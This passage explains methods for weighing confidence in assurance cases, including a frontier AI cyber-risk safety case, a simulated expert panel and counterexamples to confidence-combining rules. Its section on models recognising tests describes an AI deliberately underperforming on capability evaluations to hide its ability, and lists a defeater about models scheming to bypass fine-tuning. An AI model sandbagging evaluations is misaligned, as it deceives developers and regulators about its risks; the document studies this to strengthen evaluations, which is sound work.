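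The Forensic Science Regulator also wants experts to calibrate themselves regularly, preferably through proficiency tests in which the organisers know the right answer and, where possible, the experts don't know they are being tested. Where such tests aren't feasible, it prefers comparisons between laboratories, then internal quality checks, competence assessments and peer review. Calibration in this guidance partly means agreement with other experts, which is a weaker standard than agreement with the truth. Five engineers who trained in the same company may all give 1% for the same bad reason.

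Engineers could adopt the reporting rules unchanged. An assurance case can state both propositions, print the two probabilities beside the ratio and warn that a ratio of 30 doesn't mean 97% confidence unless the reader started at even odds. The independent assessor can act as the opposing expert, raising defeaters instead of cross-examining. An organisation could also run proficiency tests by giving its assessors the evidence from past projects, including some in which a serious fault was found later, and recording how often the evidence from the faulty projects convinced them.

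Engineers lack the kind of reference collection that a forensic expert can use to estimate a likelihood ratio. The expert in *R v T* had 8,122 shoes to count, though it was disputed whether they were the right ones. There is no collection of wrongly built reactor protection systems. Assurance also doesn't always divide the work as a court does, with the expert supplying the likelihood ratio and the jury supplying the prior. Assessors who supply both can unconsciously adjust one to get the answer they expect.

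A partial substitute is to keep every old build of the system that was later found to have a serious fault, and run today's tests on it. If the tests catch all of 30 such builds, the earlier table suggests a ratio of about 10. Even that is probably too high if the team found most of those faults by testing, because tests will find the same faults again. Faults that first appeared in operation make a harder and fairer trial, but a careful team will have few of them. Planting faults gives as many bad systems as anyone wants, but it measures only how well the tests detect the faults that engineers think of planting.

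## A frontier AI safety case weighed with these measures

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, are considering safety cases as a way to justify releasing them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of such a case. None of them had designed the method, so their study shows how well others can use confirmation measures by working from the published description.

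The case concerns misuse by cyber attackers and is an inability argument, which tries to show that the AI system lacks the ability to cause the harm. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for it in 2024. Barrett and colleagues expected more capable models to need other arguments, for example that the developer's controls would stop a model that could do harm.

### Seven days to withdraw a model

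The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two subclaims are that the system would give attackers no significant extra help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. A developer can test a model on known kinds of attack, but not on a kind that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on watching for novel attacks after release and responding to them.

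Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a hypothetical fragment. Its main claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims support it:

- Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

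A sideclaim is that these activities follow one another without delay. The claim in another branch is that a novel attack using AI would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. This rests on past novel attacks, none of which did more than that in the seven days after detection.

The past record is weak evidence for the claim about damage. The history of attacks without AI would look the same even if AI made attacks far more destructive, so the record's likelihood ratio is about 1. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the sideclaim that past attacks are a good guide to future ones. Barrett and colleagues support that sideclaim with a separate theory, and they don't claim that the fragment is a strong argument.

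### Weighing the monitoring evidence

Barrett and colleagues set out the Keynes and Eells measures and the rule that favours a second item of evidence that is surprising given the first. They applied the rule to the monitoring without using numbers. They imagined two sources of information: automated analysis of chat groups on the dark web, and threat reports shared by companies' security teams. They considered the sources diverse to the extent that attacks found by one don't appear in the other, which experts would have to judge.

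But low overlap can also count against the claim. Suppose each source finds 20 novel attacks in a year, and 16 of these appear in both, so together they have found 24. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch a second time, and the same calculation gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 attacks in total, so the monitoring missed about one. If only two attacks appear in both sources, they have found 38 between them, but the estimated total is 200, so about 162 escaped detection. This assumes that the sources work independently and that every attack is equally easy to find. Two sources that tend to find different kinds of attack could overlap little without missing so many. Since the claim is that monitoring detects *all* novel attacks, an assessor should rule out the possibility that many were missed before counting low overlap as support.

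The fragment also includes a defeater against the monitoring evidence, the claim that attackers have launched novel attacks that went undetected for weeks. Barrett and colleagues think an investigation would quite likely uphold it, and cite the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware. A log of promptly detected attacks looks much the same whether or not other attacks went unnoticed, just as the returning aircraft in Wald's problem did not show the damage that had brought others down. A more discriminating test would take attacks discovered by other means and count how many the monitoring had caught within a day.

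To continue the exercise, Barrett and colleagues assumed that only a minor doubt remained, about how quickly the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it can. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for minor doubts is to set them aside, weigh the remaining evidence, and decide separately whether to accept the risk. The rule fits badly here because the claim includes a one-day deadline. Evidence that the monitoring eventually detects attacks supports a weaker claim, which isn't enough for the seven-day total.

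Barrett and colleagues found that the method has no procedure for obtaining the probabilities in its formulas and no threshold for how much weight is enough. They presume both depend on the use case, for instance on how much harm the system could do. Structured elicitation and a break-even calculation could supply part of what is missing, but someone would still have to estimate how often inadequate monitoring would produce the same log.

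### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues lacked the access and time to consult human experts, so they simulated a panel using the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, each given one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist.

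In each round, every instance gave a probability for the event. The program stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. It then calculated an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated. It also had less information, since the human forecasts came from the last moment each question was open, sometimes more than six months later. The panel tended to be wrong more often where its members disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

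They then used the panel to estimate how likely it was that an investigation would uphold each of eight defeaters from the template. The table gives the average of ten runs and the standard deviation between runs:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
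| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut systems down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers have limited visibility of model enhancements | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

### Whether reproducible numbers are less arbitrary

Barrett and colleagues argue that such a panel is more reproducible than human experts and potentially more transparent. They published their program, so a reviewer can rerun it with a different question, model or set of roles and see what changes, which would hardly be practical with a human panel. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and got similar results over a fairly wide range.

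But the small differences between runs show only that the model gives consistent answers. All 50 instances have the same training, so averaging their answers doesn't remove errors they share, however many roles the program assigns. Giving more weight to steady answers doesn't help either, because an instance can repeat the same wrong number in every round.

The good calibration on Metaculus questions is also weaker support than it sounds. If 40% of a set of questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to every one is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Seven of the eight defeaters got nearly the same rating, which might mean they are equally likely or that the panel can't tell them apart. A panel that avoids extreme probabilities also seems a poor source for the very high ones that safety cases need.

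Forecasting questions also differ from defeaters. A Metaculus question has a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer, whereas the defeater "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither. Taken literally, it is almost certainly true, because some serious attacks have stayed undisclosed. It is unclear what 69% means here, and no later event could show that the figure was wrong.

The panel also estimates probabilities, but a confirmation measure depends on how much the evidence changed them. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting the evidence for a claim into the panel's instructions. Running the panel with and without that evidence would give a posterior and a prior. If these were 60% and 40%, the evidence would have raised the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Barrett and colleagues didn't try this comparison, which would test whether the panel responds to the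 evidence or just repeats a general impression.

So the simulated panel makes it easier to find out how a number arose, but the number can be as arbitrary as a person's guess. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model now, and a current one might rate the defeaters quite differently. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from language models.

### Confidence in the fragment

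For the confidence calculation, Barrett and colleagues didn't use the panel. They assumed a posterior for each subclaim and a probability for its sideclaim, then multiplied the two:

| Subclaim | Posterior given the evidence | Sideclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The product of the three confidences is about 22%. Including 0.8 for the sideclaim that the activities follow without delay lowers it to 17%. Better evidence alone couldn't fix this argument, because even if all three posteriors were 1, the four sideclaims would limit confidence to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%.

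Barrett and colleagues also used the more cautious "sum of doubts" method, which subtracts the doubt about each component from 1 to get a minimum confidence. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the minimum is zero.

They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident in the fragment. If its seven components (three posteriors and four sideclaims) are equally probable, each must have a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. The sum of doubts gives almost the same figure. An assessor who starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 140 to reach 99.3%. Inadequate monitoring would then have to produce the same log at most 0.7% of the time. The fragment is only a small part of the case, so the full argument would need even more certainty about each component.

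In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give values that shrink towards the top of the argument, largely regardless of its structure. They make an exception for this fragment, because each activity depends on the success of the one before it. The probability that all three succeed is

P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection ∧ revision)

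Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the subclaims are already worded conditionally in this way. For example, the revision period starts when somebody detects an attack. The product of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 is therefore exact and doesn't require the subclaims to be independent.

This is right only if the assessors gave the second and third figures assuming that the earlier activities had succeeded. The difference can be large. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, three subclaims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.61. The second and third become 0.89 and 0.95 when conditional on the earlier ones, and the product is 0.76. Barrett and colleagues note that the same staff and budget might support all three activities, so success in one could well make success in the others more likely.

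The product also gives the exact probability only for meeting all three deadlines, whereas the main claim concerns the seven-day total. If detection took two days, revision three and removal one, the developer would miss the first deadline but still take the system offline on the sixth day. The main claim's probability is therefore at least 22%, before accounting for the sideclaim about delays.

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. They compared the effects of refuting two defeaters. Refuting the one about undetected attacks raises the posterior for detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%. Refuting the other, that managers under pressure won't follow the shutdown procedure, raises the posterior for removal from 0.8 to 0.9 and confidence in the fragment from 17% to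 only 20%. Because all the components multiply, this ranking depends only on the ratios 0.85/0.6 and 0.9/0.8, and errors in the other five values scale both results by the same factor.

### Tool support and other applications

Clarissa, the tool for Assurance 2.0, builds on ASCE, Adelard's assurance case editor. SRI International lists Clarissa's developers as Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas. NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, explains that attaching confirmation measures to evidence steps makes people think about defeaters at that level of the argument. A plugin also calculates confidence using the sum of doubts, lets users adjust the results and colours each node by its confidence.

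Clarissa automates the logical checks much further than the weighing. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe a plugin that translates an assurance case into a logic program, which a solver searches for contradictions, gaps and unresolved defeaters. They applied it to ArduCopter, open-source software for small drones. Under one rule, the case can claim that testing met the aviation guidelines only if the tests cover the requirements, passed, and reached the required structural coverage. The solver can check whether the case contains all three, but not how often faulty software would have passed the same tests. Murugesan and colleagues recommend confirmation measures but don't calculate any.

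In an earlier project on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also suggested the "experimental use" of the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, 2020). This was one part of a new approach in which they had trained 50 engineers, with 200 more on a waiting list. Adelard now advertises ASCE as aligned with Assurance 2.0 and suited to arguments about autonomous systems and machine learning.

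Barrett and colleagues don't report a likelihood ratio for any item of evidence in the AI safety case, and readers can't calculate one because the paper gives posteriors without priors. With even prior odds, the posteriors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 would correspond to ratios of 1.5, 9 and 4, all below a threshold of 10. With a prior of 0.1, even the posterior of 0.6 would correspond to a ratio of 13.5.

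### When a model recognises the test

Evaluations of the model provide evidence for the other half of the case, about conventional attacks. One claim in the template is that the model didn't score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of vulnerability tasks. Barrett and colleagues give this claim a probability of 1 because it follows directly from the evaluation result. But this is only a measured claim. The useful claim is that the model can't give attackers significant help, and the support for it depends on how often a capable model would also score low.

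A capable model might get a low score because the tasks were too hard. Barrett and colleagues include this in a checklist of biases. They imagine a developer who notices that the chosen task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. A capable model is less likely to score low on an easier task, so a low score becomes better evidence of inability.

A model might also recognise that it is being evaluated and deliberately do badly. It would then get a low score however capable it was, much as a bad test oracle passes faulty software. Suppose a model without the ability scores low 98% of the time, and a capable model that tries its best scores low 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a low score then depends on the probability that a capable model would hide its ability:

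| Probability that a capable model hides its ability | Capable model scores low | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in inability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19.6 | 95% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 10.1 | 91% |
| 19% | 23% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 65% |

The third row uses the simulated panel's rating for the defeater that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, although the panel was answering a somewhat different question. At that rate, adding more tasks of the same kind, or tasks that are harder to fail, cannot raise the ratio above about 5.2 (0.98/0.19), because a model that hides its ability will do badly on all of them. A developer who ignored the possibility of hidden ability would report a ratio of 19.6 from the same score.

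Evaluators can look for evidence that is harder for a model to fake. For example, they can train models to conceal a known skill, then check whether fine-tuning or other methods bring it out. If they succeeded with all 30 such models, the highest plausible failure rate would be 9.5%, by the same calculation as for known-bad systems. At a 19% chance of hiding, a capable model would then score low only about 6% of the time after these methods, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 4.3 to about 17. This improvement assumes that models hide abilities in much the same way whether or not they were trained to.

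## Counterexamples and practitioners' objections to numerical confidence

Barrett and colleagues needed a rule for combining confidence in three subclaims into one figure for the AI safety case fragment. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and a poor one can give a misleading figure even when every input is reasonable. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA looked for such failures in twelve published techniques. A journal version followed in 2017.

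Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's own worked example, and succeeded for ten. They then altered the examples until the output became implausible, keeping the original weights and rules where they could to avoid the charge of misapplying a technique. They found counterexamples for nine, but they were testing ways of combining confidence and did not test confirmation measures.

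### A hazard analysis nobody trusts

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had proposed a standard Bayesian network for each step of an argument. Their example concludes that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated hazards A and B, which holds only if the hazard analysis found all the significant hazards. They were 90% confident that the two hazards were gone and 85% confident that the analysis was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the second figure:

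| Confidence that the hazard analysis is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who put no trust in the hazard analysis would still be 86% sure that the system was safe.

The cause is one entry in the network's probability tables. Even if the analysis is incomplete, the table gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate, so confidence in safety cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and said experts should discuss it. Reproducing the published outputs requires a 20% probability that further hazard information is obtainable, but the printed input is 85%. With 85%, the bottom row would be 74.7%, which is still far too high.

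### One subclaim split into ten

Six of the techniques let strong evidence for some claims hide missing or contrary evidence for others. One, by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, averages belief over the hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to 21 hazards, with belief of about 0.8 that the designers had dealt with each one. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it was still there, belief that the designers had dealt with all the hazards fell only from 0.801 to 0.765.

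An average also depends on how finely analysts divide the hazards. Suppose an argument has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%. The average is 72.5%. If someone divides the first subclaim into ten smaller ones, each with 95%, the average becomes

(10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

although the system and the evidence are the same as before. Bloomfield and Rushby use these figures to present the objection. Graydon and Holloway's own version uses a technique that scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system with nine well-controlled hazards and one poorly controlled one scores 1.85, and merging the nine into a single hazard lowers the score to 1.25.

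Graydon and Holloway gave another counterexample for a network that estimates the frequency and severity of failures separately, then combines the two estimates. They described two systems with the same list of failure frequencies and the same list of severities. In the first, the worst failure is among the rarest, and in the second it is the most frequent. Multiplying each failure's frequency by its severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 1 for the first system and about a million for the second, but the network gives the same result for both.

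### What applies to confirmation measures

A confirmation measure compares one item of evidence with one claim, so good evidence about one hazard can't raise the score for another. Splitting evidence also causes fewer problems, because the values of Good's measure for the parts of a test campaign add up to the value for the whole, provided the team judges each part given the earlier ones. The team must then apply any threshold to the total, because four parts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16, but none would pass a threshold of 10 separately. Graydon and Holloway also criticise three techniques because they rate evidence without reference to a claim. A likelihood ratio can't be calculated without one.

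Their complaint about inputs applies fully here. Surveys have established failure rates for hardware components in some industries, but no comparable source exists for how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. For a likelihood ratio, the missing figure is usually how often a faulty system would produce the evidence. They also object that few proposals specify what result is good enough to put a system into service, and Assurance 2.0 likewise leaves each project to set its own thresholds.

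Lack of validation may be the most important objection. Most people who proposed a technique showed only that it gave a plausible answer on one example. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski compared theirs with the judgements of 31 master's students. On a five-point scale, the technique typically differed from a student by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as students' own answers differed when they judged the same step twice. But they had tuned the technique on the same students' answers, which may not have been right.

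Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests. Results should be similar across analysts and across different acceptable arguments for the same system. Over many systems, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents. The proficiency tests described earlier, which use evidence from past projects, would check likelihood ratios in a similar way.

### Rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby answered these criticisms in their December 2025 report. Besides leaving the calculation until an argument has passed its logical checks, they now choose the rule for combining subclaims according to how those subclaims relate to each other. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in one subclaim and 90% in another, so the doubts are 5% and 10%:

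| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Both subclaims must be true, and they may be related in any way | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) | 85% |
| Product | Both must be true, and they are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
| Weighted average | Each subclaim covers a separate share of the possible problems | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 | 92.5% |
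| Larger value | Both cover the same problems and may overlap completely | max(0.95, 0.90) | 95% |
| Product of doubts | Both cover the whole parent claim in independent ways | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 | 99.5% |

Testing and static analysis can each show that a program has no unreachable code. If they are independent, a problem goes undetected only when both miss it, so the combined doubt is the product of the two doubts. When an argument is divided by hazard, the overall confidence is instead an average weighted by each part's share of the total risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, such as both together. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the average is 90.5%.

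The remaining doubt ranges from 0.5% to 15% for the same two inputs, depending on the rule. Choosing the wrong rule can therefore do more harm than a fairly large error in either subclaim.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend combining confidence by the product or the sum of doubts throughout an argument, because all its claims need to be true. But an argument with 100 independent premises, each with 99% confidence, gets about 37% from the product and zero from the sum of doubts, however the team arranges the premises. Under the product rule, adding static analysis to successful tests would also lower confidence from 95% to 85.5%, though the analysis was meant to raise it. They now keep both rules for special cases such as the AI safety case fragment, and for finding weak subclaims, since one low value sharply lowers the result of either rule.

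### Where the reply succeeds

The reply fully deals with the hazard analysis. In Assurance 2.0 the completeness of the hazard analysis would be a sideclaim, and an assessor with only 0.1% confidence in that sideclaim would reject the argument before calculating anything. Doing the calculation anyway gives 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the low figure as 0.01% and so get 0.009%.) With the original 85% the result is 76.5%, and with 99.9% it is 89.9%, so confidence in safety now depends heavily on the hazard analysis.

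The logical check also protects against hidden weak subclaims. If one of 21 hazards has very low confidence, its subclaim shouldn't count as true, so the parent claim shouldn't either. The check works only if assessors consider the posterior as well as the support, because an improbable subclaim can pass a threshold set only on the likelihood ratio, as in the rare-fault example.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived. They argue that the subclaims in such a step follow natural divisions, and that smaller parts deserve less confidence, as when a team divides one test campaign into ten. The second point is true of test campaigns but not of hazards, because an engineer who is 95% sure that a hazard is under control can't be less sure that one part of it is.

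Their own formula gives a better answer when the subclaims are weighted by risk. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, each of its ten parts carries 5%, and the average stays at 72.5%. The jump to 90.9% came from giving all eleven subclaims equal weight. But someone still has to choose the weights. The average is 54.5% if the first subclaim carries 10% of the risk and 90.5% if it carries 90%. A team that wanted a high figure could give more weight to whatever it had good evidence for. A reviewer can at least see the weights and ask for the reasons, which is harder when the figure depends on how someone drew up the hazard list.

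The weighted average can also be the wrong probability for the parent claim. Suppose the parent claim is that the designers have dealt with every hazard, and the assessor is only 50% sure that they have dealt with hazard B. The parent claim can't be more than 50% probable, because it is true only if the claim about hazard B is. An average of 72.5% would repeat the error people make about Linda the bank teller. The average is a sensible probability that the system will cope with the next hazardous situation, if each hazard's weight is the chance that it will be the one that arises. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition suits this claim about the next situation, because they define the rule over possible scenarios, each of which falls into one part.

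Product of doubts has its own difficulties. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims it gives 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the true figure could be anything from 49%, if the two overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all. The rule can also count the prior twice. Suppose an assessor was already 80% sure that the program had no unreachable code, and that testing alone would raise this to 95% and static analysis alone to 90%. The likelihood ratios are 4.75 and 2.25. If the two items are conditionally independent, the posterior odds are

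4 × 4.75 × 2.25 = 42.75

which is a probability of 97.7%, not 99.5%. The remaining doubt is more than four times as large as the rule implies. With a prior of 50% the correct answer would be 99.4%, and the rule would be nearly right. When several items support the same claim, a team can avoid this error by multiplying likelihood ratios and including the prior once.

Bloomfield and Rushby get another odd result when they multiply by confidence in the sideclaim that testing and static analysis are diverse enough. With 90% for the sideclaim, the combined figure falls from 99.5% to 89.6%, below the 95% from testing alone. The extra evidence has made the result worse, though they take this only as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, testing would still give 95%, so the combined figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% +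 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

### What practitioners think

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries such as cars, defence, aviation and rail. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Of the other five, two knew of no such methods and three gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify. Only two of the 19 had used a quantitative method on a real system.

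Many of the critics doubted that the methods give trustworthy results. Some thought "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because engineers are used to trusting numbers. Without a number, people have to look for other grounds for confidence. Others thought a few figures can't represent everything in an assurance case. One participant imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence and then having to defend the mathematics behind the figure. Another doubted that people who understand their engineering processes well can turn that understanding into numbers.

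Ten participants said that results are difficult to interpret. Diemert and colleagues ask, for example, whether a calculated confidence of 0.82 is high enough to deploy the system, or whether 0.87 would be. Thirteen mentioned the extra work. One recent Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 nodes needs at least 1,500 numbers.

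All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent assessors, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One said their organisation had written a safety case for each release of a product, then used defeaters for the first time and found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, around a dozen of them hard to fix. The same participant was the only one to favour quantitative methods, having found that experts give useful answers when they start from a provisional prior, even an arbitrary one, and revise it.

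Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for practitioners in general. Most of their questions were open-ended, so participants may have left out methods that didn't come to mind. They also asked about quantitative methods in general, not confirmation measures, and they asked before Bloomfield and Rushby published the new rules. Since so few participants had seriously used a numerical method, their answers are better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of how well the methods work.

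Bloomfield and Rushby hope that their simple calculations, used alongside reviews, will allay these concerns. Their method addresses the worry that a number will replace judgement, because assessors calculate it last, but not the doubts about where the inputs come from. Using confirmation measures qualitatively avoids most of the objections, since a reviewer can ask, without writing down a probability, whether a faulty system would have passed the same test. That question would fit easily into practitioners' existing reviews and checklists.

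### Counting resolved doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed a measure that needs no probabilities. In their eliminative approach, a team lists the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and investigates each one. A result of 10 out of 12 means that the team has resolved ten of the twelve defeaters it found. Goodenough and his colleagues call this a Baconian probability, but it isn't a probability of 10/12 that the claim is true.

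The method can expose weak evidence that a high prior would hide. If a reviewer objects that faulty software would pass the same tests, the doubt stays unresolved until the team finds better evidence, however much everyone trusts the software. But the count of resolved doubts gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and a team can inflate it by splitting doubts. For example, a team that has resolved one of two doubts can divide the resolved one into ten and report 10 out of 11. Diemert and colleagues add that a team can often reword a claim as a defeater, which may raise confidence artificially, and that there is no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts.

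Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence. Some hold that it only restores confidence to its level before anyone raised the doubt, and others that the investigation justifies some increase. Bayes' rule suggests that the answer depends on the investigation. Passing it is evidence for the claim if a false claim would probably have failed, but not if the investigation would have dismissed the doubt whether or not the claim was true.

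### Belief functions

An ordinary probability can't distinguish ignorance from evidence on both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, separates them by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. After a clean report from an untried analysis tool, the assessor might assign 0.3 to "the software is correct" and nothing to "the software is faulty", leaving 0.7 uncommitted. Belief in correctness is 0.3, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the opposite, is 1. A probability of 0.3 would mean a 70% chance that the software is faulty, which a clean report gives no reason to think.

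Weak evidence therefore shows up as a large uncommitted share. Dempster's rule combines independent sources, and when none of them counts against the claim, their uncommitted shares multiply. Two reports that each leave 0.7 uncommitted together leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and give a belief of 0.51, and ten give about 0.97. As with multiplied likelihood ratios, the result is worthless if the reports share a blind spot. The formula in this case is the same as product of doubts, but here it doesn't count a prior twice, because the remainder represents ignorance, not the probability that the claim is false.

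Conflicting evidence is harder to handle. Suppose one report assigns 0.8 to "correct", another assigns 0.8 to "faulty", and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest, giving 0.44 to each side and leaving 0.11 uncommitted. The combined result leaves less uncommitted than either report did, even though the assessor now knows that one of the reports must be wrong.

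Graydon and Holloway found a similar problem in a technique that uses a modified version of Dempster's rule. They imagined a system with four safety requirements, where confidence is very high that it meets three and very low about the fourth. The technique assigned 0.973 to "very high confidence" in the system's safety, compared with 0.988 when all four were well supported. Dempster's rule is for combining reports from several sources on the same question, but each requirement is a separate question.

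Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to evaluate evidence. They think belief functions could be a reasonable way to do this, but would fit badly with the logical reasoning above the evidence. They also note that researchers have proposed many alternatives to Dempster's rule without settling on one. Belief functions let an assessor record that they know little about a tool, which a single likelihood ratio can't do. But the team would still have to run the tool on software with known faults to replace the uncommitted 0.7 with something more useful.
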